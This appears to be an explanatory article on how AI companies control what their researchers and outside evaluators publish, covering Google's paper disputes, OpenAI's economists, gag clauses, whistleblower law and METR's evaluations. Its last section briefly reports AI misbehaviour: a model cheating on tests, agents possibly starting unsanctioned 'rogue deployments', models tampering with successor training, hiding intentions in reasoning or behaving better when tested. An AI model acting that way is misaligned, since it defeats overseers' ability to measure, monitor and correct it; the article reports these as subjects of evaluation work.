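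Some words also have a legal meaning that researchers don't intend. Carlini and colleagues write that memorisation is a "privacy infringement" if it causes someone's data to be used outside its intended context. They apply a theory of privacy in which sharing even a public phone number can be an infringement if the context is wrong, but a hurried reader might think they meant a violation of privacy law. "Breach" is even riskier, because European law requires companies to report many breaches of personal data to a regulator, generally within 72 hours. If a Google paper used the word loosely, someone could ask why Google hadn't reported a breach.

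The company is also responsible for what its staff publish. In American courts, an employee's statement about their own work can generally serve as evidence against the employer. If a Google researcher writes that language models infringe copyright, a publisher suing Google will want to quote it, even if the researcher had no legal basis for the remark.

Carlini's later experience gives some support to this worry. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he describes how lawyers on both sides of copyright cases cite his papers, sometimes wrongly. In one filing, lawyers argued that a study of the image generator Stable Diffusion had found only 109 copies of training images among 175 million generated images, or about one in 1.6 million. But the researchers had tested 350,000 training images and generated 500 pictures for each, so the right comparison was 109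 out of 350,000, or about one in 3,200.

Carlini thinks even the correct figure is weak evidence about copyright, because the team was looking for private information, not art. He also writes that he has no legal training and that lawyers shouldn't care about his opinion of what the law ought to be, which is a good argument for having a lawyer read such papers. But his own remedy was to explain at length what the experiments had and hadn't measured. Deleting a result doesn't stop people from misreading the rest, and a lawyer who wanted the paper to be accurate could have asked the authors to add a paragraph instead.

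A reviewer may be right that a paper's wording goes beyond its evidence. The GPT-2 study used a public model trained on public web pages, and the team masked personal details, so "risks" is arguably a better word than "dangers" for what it found. But if "concerns" is changed to "considerations", readers no longer learn that the authors thought the finding was bad, because a consideration can count in favour of something.

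### Corrections and softening

A reviewer who corrects a claim can say what is wrong with it. BusinessLIVE reports that Dean did this at a staff meeting in February 2021, when he objected to papers that cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and ignore better figures. Gebru, whose paper he had criticised on similar grounds, defended her citation. Other people could check the numbers and decide whether he was right. The request to give the recommendation paper a positive tone did not identify any claim to check.

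Toning down language is fair, if irritating, when reviewers do it to praise as well as criticism. Carlini described the word changes as "negative-to-neutral". A reviewer who disliked all exaggeration would also replace words such as "breakthrough" in papers about Google's successes.

If a team trained a model on copyrighted books and wrote in its draft, "We infringed the copyright of 10,000 authors", a lawyer could reasonably change the sentence to "The training data included 10,000 books under copyright". This keeps the fact and removes a legal conclusion that the team is not qualified to draw. Changing it to "We trained on a wide range of text" would remove the fact as well, and readers could not tell that anything was missing.

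The reported edits to the three Google papers vary a lot by this standard.

| Reported edit | Possible correction | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing claims about copyright and European privacy law | The authors were not lawyers | A warning that such leaks might be illegal |
| "Dangers" to "risks" | The study demonstrated a possible harm, not an actual one | Very little |
| "Concerns" to "considerations" | None obvious | The authors' opinion that the finding is bad |
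| Removing YouTube from the recommendation paper | None obvious | The fact that the problem might affect a Google product |
| Toning down Google Translate's mistakes | Some translations may have needed only small changes | Little, because the figures stayed in |

None of the three papers seems to have lost its main technical result. The recommendation paper probably lost the most, since it was about what companies do with their products and its authors could no longer discuss their employer's products. The edits may have affected later papers more than these three, since a long argument with reviewers gives a researcher a good reason to pick a safer subject.

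Editing a paper is also milder than withholding it. Google DeepMind later reportedly withheld some work that made Gemini look bad.

### What Google promised to change

At a meeting in February 2021, Google's research executives tried to regain their staff's trust by announcing the risk questionnaire and promising to spare most papers extra vetting. Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director who had joined from Uber a few months earlier, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that Google needed to learn to accept the discomfort of self-critical research, according to BusinessLIVE.

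These changes were sensible, but they dealt mainly with which papers went to reviewers and how well authors understood the procedure. Carlini had complained about what reviewers could do to a paper. To fix that, Google would have needed a rule limiting lawyers to correcting legal claims, or at least requiring them to give a reason for each change.

Google later reported, in a single sentence, that it had made its research review more consistent and transparent, appointed personnel specialists to review sensitive departures, and more than doubled its staff retention team. Google seems to have seen the episode largely as a personnel problem. Greater consistency is also a modest goal, because a review could achieve it by softening every critical paper.

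Google staff could still publish on sensitive subjects. The company listed a paper on the environmental impact of large models among its publications for 2021, and counted more than 500 papers on responsible innovation since 2018. This record does not show how freely staff could criticise the company in such papers.

### OpenAI's economists

A paper can damage a company's reputation without mentioning any fault in its products. For example, it might find that accountants could lose their jobs because a model does their work perfectly. OpenAI employs economists to study effects like this. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had become reluctant to publish their negative findings and that at least two members of the team had left.

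Tom Cunningham resigned from OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that his team faced a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At OpenAI, he co-authored published research on how people use ChatGPT. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*.

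Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. Because it was putting AI into the world, he wrote, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes".

This could mean that OpenAI should try to do something about the harms its economists find, which is hard to disagree with. It could also mean that the company should wait to publish bad news until it has a solution. That would make sense for a software flaw, which attackers can exploit until someone repairs it. But nobody can use an estimate of job losses to put more people out of work. Governments need time to prepare and would have to pay for retraining and unemployment benefits, so a delay mostly harms the people who could act on the finding.

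OpenAI denied holding back research. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since it hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team's analysis covered disruptions as well as benefits. This doesn't really answer Cunningham, because a larger team can publish more papers and still withhold unwelcome ones.

The accounts in eWeek and Gizmodo rely heavily on Wired's anonymous sources and do not identify any paper that OpenAI blocked or changed. The evidence is therefore weaker than in Google's case, where reporters had a draft and an email with specific edits. OpenAI's managers may have rejected finished papers, or they may have steered the team towards questions likely to have favorable answers. In one recent report, the team found that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding can be correct without showing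 whether employers will use the extra time to employ fewer people.

The team's place in the company makes such steering easier. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who made his name handling political scandals. Google's researchers had to consult public relations staff about sensitive topics, whereas OpenAI's economists worked under Lehane, the executive responsible for the company's political relations. If they already knew what he wanted a paper to say, he would not need to edit it.

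Complaints about publishing at OpenAI had started earlier. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, left in October 2024 and wrote that the company was so prominent, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. Brundage had led the AGI Readiness team, which included a group working on economic research, and OpenAI broke it up when he left (Fortune, 2024). His account is milder than Cunningham's. It suggests that too many people had a say and could each find something to object to, without anyone necessarily trying to suppress bad news.

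Bad news about AI has been less of a problem for other companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large part of office work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would favour it. Sacks had political reasons to say so, but warnings can serve a company's interests. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, so an alarming forecast damages its reputation less than it would damage OpenAI's. Publishing bad news about AI in general is therefore weaker evidence of independence than publishing bad news about the company's own products.

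OpenAI has since brought in more outside economists. It lists three part-time economists in residence, from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, and three visiting doctoral students. It has also started an Economic Research Exchange, which supports 14 projects by researchers at universities such as Chicago, Berkeley and Harvard. In its call for proposals, OpenAI said it would judge applications on criteria including rigour, feasibility and how well they fitted the programme's priorities.

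Professors are harder to silence than employees, because OpenAI can't fire them and their careers depend on publishing. A professor who finds that AI is destroying jobs can post the paper independently, unless they have signed an agreement that gives OpenAI a say in publication. But the company still chooses which projects to support, and an economist who needs its help with a second study also has some reason to soften the findings of the first.

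## When authors and reviewers disagree

Disputes over papers usually stay inside the company, and most end with a revision. Two at Google became public after the company parted with the researcher at the centre of each. One was over a paper in which Timnit Gebru and her co-authors surveyed the dangers of large language models. The other was over a paper in which Satrajit Chatterjee and his colleagues tried to show that one of Google's published results was weaker than it looked.

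### What the Stochastic Parrots paper argued

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, and nobody invited Gebru's Ethical AI team. The same month, Simonite reports, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of such models. Bender had not, so they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Margaret Mitchell and three other members of her team. The paper had seven authors, five of them at Google.

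*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is named for the way a language model can repeat words, as a parrot does, without knowing what they mean. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in which words come out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* describes a draft with 128 references and four main warnings.

The first warning was that training a large model uses a lot of electricity. The draft cited a 2019 study which estimated that one especially demanding procedure would emit 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The benefits go mostly to rich organisations, while climate change hurts poor communities most. The second warning was that developers train these models on more text than anyone can check, so the models pick up abusive language and reflect the habits of people who write a lot online.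 Third, the authors thought the money and talent going into ever larger models would be better spent on smaller, carefully chosen datasets or on systems that might actually understand language. The fourth warning was that fluent text fools people. In 2017, police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

The paper contained no new experiments, no trade secrets and nothing a criminal could use. Mitchell expected readers to find it boring, and an academic who saw it after submission called it "middle of the road". But it mentioned BERT, the language model behind Google's search engine, more than a dozen times, so Google had a commercial reason to care how the paper described the model.

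### October to December 2020

Gebru filed the paper on October 7 and got approval the next day. The authors then submitted it to a conference on fairness in computing. Gebru told Jeff Dean about the draft that month, after he encouraged her in her annual review to help make language software consistent with Google's AI Principles. He answered that the subject was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it.

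Nothing more seems to have happened until the week before Thanksgiving, when Gebru got about two and a half hours' notice of an afternoon meeting. No one would tell her what it was about. In the meeting, Megan Kacholia, her manager's manager, told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by November 27. Gebru complained in her email to colleagues, which Platformer printed, that this date had nothing to do with the conference's schedule and fell in a week when almost everyone would be away.

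On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her the objections from a confidential document he had been ordered not to send her. According to Gebru and her notes from the time, the document proposed no specific edits. The objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually", that it was too bleak, and that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. That last claim would have been worth a paragraph in the paper if Google had been willing to back it up. Gebru sent a written response on November 27, titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

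Kacholia wrote on Monday, November 30, asking for confirmation that the paper would be withdrawn or the names removed. On Tuesday Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after enough time to make sure her team could cope. In the second, sent to a mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people, told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference, and suggested looking for ways to apply pressure from outside.

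Kacholia replied on Wednesday, December 2, that Google could not agree to the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru's email proposed, because parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru was on a road trip at the time and first heard from a member of her team that she had "resigned".

### Dean's account and the team's

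Dean complained that the paper was filed late and left out research, and he told staff that Gebru had resigned. Her team answered that many people had read the paper beforehand, that nobody gave the authors a chance to revise it, and that Google had fired her.

Whether Gebru resigned depends partly on how resignation is defined. She had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them. But she had asked to negotiate a last day, and Google picked one for her without telling Bengio, who knew of no resignation. Vice adds that California law counts workers as fired if they announce a departure date and the employer ends the job immediately. Gebru had not yet named a date, so the rule may not fit her case exactly, but Google could have let her work for another month and chose not to.

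Dean had a point about the paper's quality. In April 2021, he and other Google researchers calculated that the 2019 study had overestimated the carbon dioxide emissions from the demanding procedure by a factor of about 88. A survey that repeats a number this far off does need correcting. But the correction was not in print when Gebru's team filed the draft, so they could not have cited it, and adding it would have taken one or two sentences. The draft also did mention some research on making models smaller and measuring their bias, and argued that these efforts were not enough. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was very open to suggestions for other references.

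Dean wrote that Google wanted its review to rival that of scientific journals. Journals normally send authors the reviewers' comments and let them respond, which Google did not do here. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

Employees offered Simonite other explanations. One who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI, with closer ties to Google's product groups, felt that Gebru was intruding on their territory. It is still unclear who first decided that the paper had to be withdrawn.

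### Late approvals

Gebru's defenders addressed the question of lateness in a letter published by Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff group that had organised protests in 2018. They reported that most internal approvals came right before the deadline and that 41% came after it.

An approval that arrives after the deadline is of little use unless the authors have already submitted, so the figure suggests that Google's researchers often submitted first and got permission later. Gebru's team at least had an approval, even if Dean thought that someone had given it too soon. Google probably didn't treat her paper differently only because she broke the two-week rule.

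However, the figure measures when reviewers approved papers, not when authors filed them. A paper filed a month early but approved late counts the same as one filed the night before the deadline. The figure also leaves out papers that reviewers refused or authors abandoned, and it doesn't separate routine papers from sensitive ones. A manager might approve a late paper on image compression but still want the full two weeks for one about the search engine. The people who compiled the figure were on Gebru's side, and outsiders couldn't check their records. The figure weakens one of Dean's reasons, but it doesn't show whether the objections to the paper's content were sincere.

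### The paper comes out anyway

The paper appeared at the conference in March 2021 under four names: Bender, Gebru, the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. According to the acknowledgements, seven people had done the work, and an employer had required some of them to remove their names.

Google had no authority over Bender, who had tenure at a public university. She gave the draft to a reporter and asked the magazine not to name the other Google authors because she feared what might happen to them. The paper drew on published research, so nobody needed Google's data or computers to finish it. A company has very little power to suppress a paper of this kind, and Google's attempt turned a survey that a co-author had expected to be boring into one of the best-known papers in AI ethics.

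The attempt drew protests from inside and outside Google. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition in support of Gebru. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years at Google, and David Baker, a director who had been there for 16, resigned in protest. The conference dropped Google as a sponsor, a Canadian academic turned down a $60,000 grant from the company, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mitchell had told executives that publishing the paper would support the argument that Google could police itself. Dean later admitted that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

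Other employees may have drawn a different lesson, since Gebru and then Mitchell lost their jobs while the executives kept theirs. Bender feared that the episode would discourage research at other companies too, because many leading experts in AI ethics worked for them.

### A rebuttal of Google's chip-design paper

The other dispute was about a measurable claim. Engineers have to arrange the large blocks of a computer chip, such as memory, so that the chip is small and fast and uses little power. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their software had learned to do this by practising on other chip designs. They wrote that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google used the software to design its own AI chips.

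Chatterjee, a researcher at Google, led a group that tested the method against stronger alternatives. One was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s in which a program moves blocks at random, keeps the moves that help, and sometimes accepts a bad one to avoid getting stuck. The group concluded that older methods and commercial software could do as well or better.

Google had allowed the group to do this work, but a committee refused to let it publish the results. According to The New York Times, which broke the story in May 2022, members of the group argued that the refusal violated the AI Principles' commitment to scientific excellence and said they wanted to take the matter to Pichai and the board of Google's parent company. Google dismissed Chatterjee soon after they said this, in March 2022.

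Google said it had dismissed Chatterjee "with cause" and did not explain further. Zoubin Ghahramani, by then a vice president of research, said the company had vetted the *Nature* paper thoroughly and had also investigated the rebuttal, finding that it did not meet the company's standards. Goldie said that Chatterjee had asked to take over the project in 2019, that she and Mirhoseini had declined, and that he had been spreading misinformation about their work ever since. His lawyer replied that the authors were attacking him for seeking scientific transparency. Chatterjee sued Google in California, alleging that it had fired him for objecting to the use of overstated results in talks with a prospective cloud customer.

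Other people could test the method because Google had published much of its code. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego ran it on several chip designs and found that human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing generally did better. Kahng's criticism was awkward for Google because he had written the article in *Nature* that welcomed the original paper. He later withdrew that article.

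Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego test was unfair. Their software is supposed to improve with experience, they said, but Kahng's team had trained it from scratch on each design. The team had also used a twentieth as many experience-collecting processes and half as many graphics chips, stopped the training too early, and tested designs unlike modern chips. The three researchers also objected that another prominent critic, Igor Markov, worked for a company that sells competing design software.

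The complaint that the method was tested without pre-training is serious, because a chess program that had never played a game would also lose to an older program. But Google had not released its own pre-trained model when the San Diego team ran its tests, so the team would have had to pre-train one itself, without Google's private chip designs. Google's best evidence is that it kept using the method for later generations of its chips, which it would be unlikely to do if the method made them worse. This shows that the method is useful to Google, but not that it beats every alternative.

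*Nature* put a notice on the paper in September 2023 warning readers that others had questioned its performance claims. A year later the journal published an addendum with more detail about the method, removed the notice and let the paper stand. Google released a pre-trained model at about the same time.

### Judging a critique of one's own work

A year after Google fired Chatterjee, a peer-reviewed conference accepted the San Diego study, which reached much the same conclusion as the rebuttal. The committee may still have been right to reject that draft, but the study's acceptance makes it more likely that the rebuttal was at least worth publishing, and that experts should have debated it in public from the start.

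Google had a large stake in the answer because it had announced the result in a famous journal, used it in its own chips and might have used it to attract customers. Publishing a mistaken rebuttal would embarrass mostly Google, while suppressing a correct one would mainly hurt other researchers, who might spend months building on a result that was weaker than they thought. Even a completely honest reviewer who works for the company will notice the first kind of mistake much sooner than the second.

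It helps somewhat if colleagues who didn't work on the original paper review the critique, but they still share an employer and may share a boss. Dean ran the research division and later co-authored the reply to the critics. A better check is to hold both papers to the same standard. If reviewers require the critique to compare methods on modern chips, with no limit on computing, they should also ask whether the original paper compared its method with the best available competitors.

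The company could also leave the scientific judgment to a journal. *Nature* considers critiques of its papers and can print them with a reply from the original authors. Google could have checked the rebuttal for confidential chip data, let the group submit it with a note that the company disagreed, and had Goldie and Mirhoseini answer it. If the rebuttal was as poor as Google said, *Nature*'s reviewers would probably have rejected it, and it would have been hard to accuse Google of hiding it.

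### What an author can do

When reviewers object to a paper, its author will usually try to revise it first. This works well when the reviewers say what is wrong. Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors, for example, could argue with Google's lawyers about individual words, while Gebru had no objections that specific to respond to.

Appealing is harder, because the author needs someone who has the authority to reverse the decision but did not make it. Gebru sent her response to Kacholia, who had given the order. Chatterjee's group could appeal to a committee, and after that only to the chief executive and the board. An appeal can also run past the conference deadline, which may delay the paper by half a year even if the author wins.

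Authors can take their names off a paper, as three members of Gebru's team did, if they have co-authors elsewhere who are willing to publish it. They lose the credit, as two of the recommendation paper's authors did at first. The half-price training team doesn't have this option if everyone on it works for the same company.

An author who leaves the company can sometimes publish the paper afterwards, depending on what it contains. Anyone can rewrite a survey of published research. A university researcher can repeat a test on public chip designs, though it may take a year. But the half-price method would still be confidential.

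Researchers also leave because of publication constraints in general, without a dispute over a particular paper. Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly for this reason, perhaps without any paper having been suppressed. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought it reasonable for a company to limit some of what its researchers publish. But he had not always agreed with OpenAI's decisions, and he expected some of his work to have more influence if he did it independently.

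Threatening to resign works if the company badly wants to keep the author, which is often true of top AI researchers. But it is risky because it gives the company a way to get rid of a troublesome employee without formally firing them. Gebru threatened to resign if Google didn't meet a condition, without setting a date, and Google used the threat to end her employment less than two days later.

The remaining option is to speak out, inside the company or in public. Authors who do this need evidence, and collecting it can also get them into trouble. After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her company email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential business documents out of the company.

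### Contracts that outlast the job

Former employees usually remain bound by a confidentiality clause, and some have also agreed to a non-disparagement clause, which forbids even true criticism based only on public facts. If Google had blocked a paper by an author bound by both, the confidentiality clause would stop the author from posting the results, and the non-disparagement clause could stop them from saying that Google was wrong to block it.

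OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise.

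Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain agreed to a similar clause when they joined. It came to public attention through Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she resigned on October 20, 2026 over Google's military work. She objected to a cloud computing contract with Israel and a newer deal with the Pentagon, not to the handling of a research paper. Liguori spoke to reporters despite the prospect of a lawsuit. She said she had been ready for Google to fire her, but that being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies was different.

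Her colleagues then found the same clause in their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to a November 3 Washington Post report recounted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee told the Post that the public often has no other way to learn about the harms of such a fast-changing technology.

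A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. A spokesperson said that Google had recently changed new employees' contracts so that the restriction ends when they leave, and pointed to internal channels for raising safety concerns, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). But existing contracts did not change, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) noted, and employees wanted Google to change those too.

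They had good reason to ask. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to use its rights if someone has relied on that promise, but the company can sometimes withdraw it after giving notice. A researcher who plans to criticise Google in ten years would have to trust whoever runs it then. A signed amendment would remove the doubt, and Google would lose nothing by it if it doesn't intend to sue. One employee argued in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* that if the clause is unenforceable, its only purpose is "to basically intimidate people". The clause may just be left over from an old template, but it would still intimidate a nervous employee.

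Even the new contracts do little to help an author in a dispute over a paper. The ban on criticism still applies to current staff, including any author arguing with a reviewer. A former DeepMind researcher could say that the lab suppresses important work, but could not describe that work because it stays confidential.

### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower protection laws can override both kinds of clause, but they mostly cover evidence of danger or lawbreaking. Refusing to publish a sound paper is usually legal, so an author has to show that the paper reveals something the law covers.

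| Law | What the information must point to | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health or safety, environmental damage, or a cover-up of one of these | The employer or a regulator, and the public under stricter conditions |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A violation of a law or regulation | Government agencies, or people in the company who can deal with it |
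| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can deal with it |

The British law gives the most protection to someone who wants to go public. It covers former workers as well as current ones, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so Google's clause could not have stopped all criticism. But the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Before going to the press, they must normally also have told the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A worker who reasonably believes that the company is helping to commit a crime may qualify, but one who objects to a lawful contract on moral grounds probably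 won't.

SB 53 was written for AI companies, but it covers few of their employees and few papers. It protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at a company that develops frontier models. What they disclose generally has to concern a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The law would not protect an economist whose employer objects to a forecast of job losses, because neither the economist's job nor the paper's subject qualifies.

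These laws would be of little help with most of the disputed papers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discussed environmental damage, but it drew on studies that were already public. A paper showing that a rival's product is better may embarrass the company, but it reveals no wrongdoing. Chatterjee had a more promising argument, because misleading a customer about what a product can do may be illegal. But his claim depended on what Google did with the disputed result, not on its refusal to publish the rebuttal.

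Legal protection is strongest for an author whose paper describes a real danger. For example, a safety researcher in California might find that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and the company might block the paper but still plan to release the model. State law would let the researcher report the finding to the attorney general and would bar the company from punishing them for it. A federal law from 2016 also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither law lets the researcher post the paper. Posting it could help someone make the pathogen, so the limit may be desirable here, but it also applies to papers that would endanger nobody.

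## Company control over outside evaluators' reports and legally required disclosures

AI companies also review reports by people they don't employ. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and readers trust them partly because they don't work for the developer. But much of the evidence evaluators need is on the developer's computers, and the company can demand some control over the report as a condition of access.

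### Why evaluators need permission

Once a model is public, evaluators can test it and publish what they like. The nonprofit METR did this in 2025 with the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels those tests "No company involvement" and its test of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 "Partnership". METR takes no payment for this work, though some companies give it free use of their models.

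Apollo Research looks for models that scheme against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model misses a lot. A model might do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how the company handles the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy in use. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual during it.

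Outside evaluators have to see unreleased models, training records and reports of internal incidents for their investigations. Companies normally share these only under a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement can also give the company the right to read the evaluators' report, remove parts of it or refuse to approve it.

### What different contracts allow

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave companies the least control of any arrangement METR has described with major American companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and told METR how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR then wrote the public report and showed the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no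 right to approve it.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not very robust ones. That conclusion is unflattering to the companies, so METR clearly had some freedom. But it also listed the ways the companies influenced the report. Any of them could withdraw without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR mentioned cuts only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it objected to relatively few. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

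No contract required that last kind of restraint. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and an evaluator that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to write politely about the current one.

A stricter contract lets the company check the evaluators' text for confidential information. In 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to commit sabotage with catastrophic results. Anthropic read METR's review before publication because the two organisations had signed a non-disclosure agreement. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both sides understood informally that Anthropic was checking the text for confidential information, not approving its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

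The strictest contracts require approval of the whole text. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June 2026 post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that the review was about confidentiality, and it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

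OpenAI approved some embarrassing findings. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR normally estimates the length of software task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. That estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

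This is weaker evidence of OpenAI's tolerance than it seems. The public sees only the posts that a company approves, and METR's evaluation gave OpenAI no reason to delay a launch, because METR judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. An informal understanding is easy to keep when the findings are mild. The understanding would matter much more if an evaluator concluded that a company should cancel a product worth billions, and the company's lawyers would probably then check what the contract allows.

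The terms also don't seem to loosen steadily. OpenAI had no right to approve METR's industry report in May 2026, but it did have the right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post a month later.

### Asking an outsider to judge the cuts

In the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the differences between the full report and the version Anthropic planned to publish, and gave METR both documents.

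METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons held up, whether the cuts were fair given the public's interest in knowing, and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were fairly small and covered matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed across generations. Anthropic marked where each one was made. METR thought the cuts were reasonable on balance and that the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors.

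One group of cuts did matter to the argument. To show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Anthropic relied partly on an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the estimate for the public. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate, but did not publish the figure. METR agreed with that decision, although it had not been able to verify the figure directly.

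This kind of review can also improve the report. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could describe this exchange but could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list of questions. METR had also managed to interview only one employee to check those answers.

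METR did the same for a later model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), again with the unredacted text. But this method only covers what the company wrote down and then removed. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic made no specific cuts that it wanted METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that was never in the text, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and published only summaries of it. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A company can therefore avoid having its redactions judged by writing a vaguer report.

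METR still published an unfavourable verdict on that report, writing in the executive summary that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement can openly disagree with the company, though the disagreement is milder than saying that the model is dangerous.

### The negotiations of October 2026

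In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its unreleased systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, then signed an open letter on what such promises should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to give evaluators full editorial control, limit their non-disclosure agreements and protect them from retaliation. It would allow redactions only for a short list of reasons.

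Both companies had promised to give up some control, but until at least October 5 they were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Stan's summary of Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The Reuters story cites two people familiar with the talks. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

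The companies worried mainly that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. This fear is reasonable because the same few organisations work with most of the big developers, and people can't forget what they have seen. Companies also worry about their own staff. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI fired three employees on October 1 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Evaluators already take precautions. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The strictest limits information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who use a codename even among themselves.

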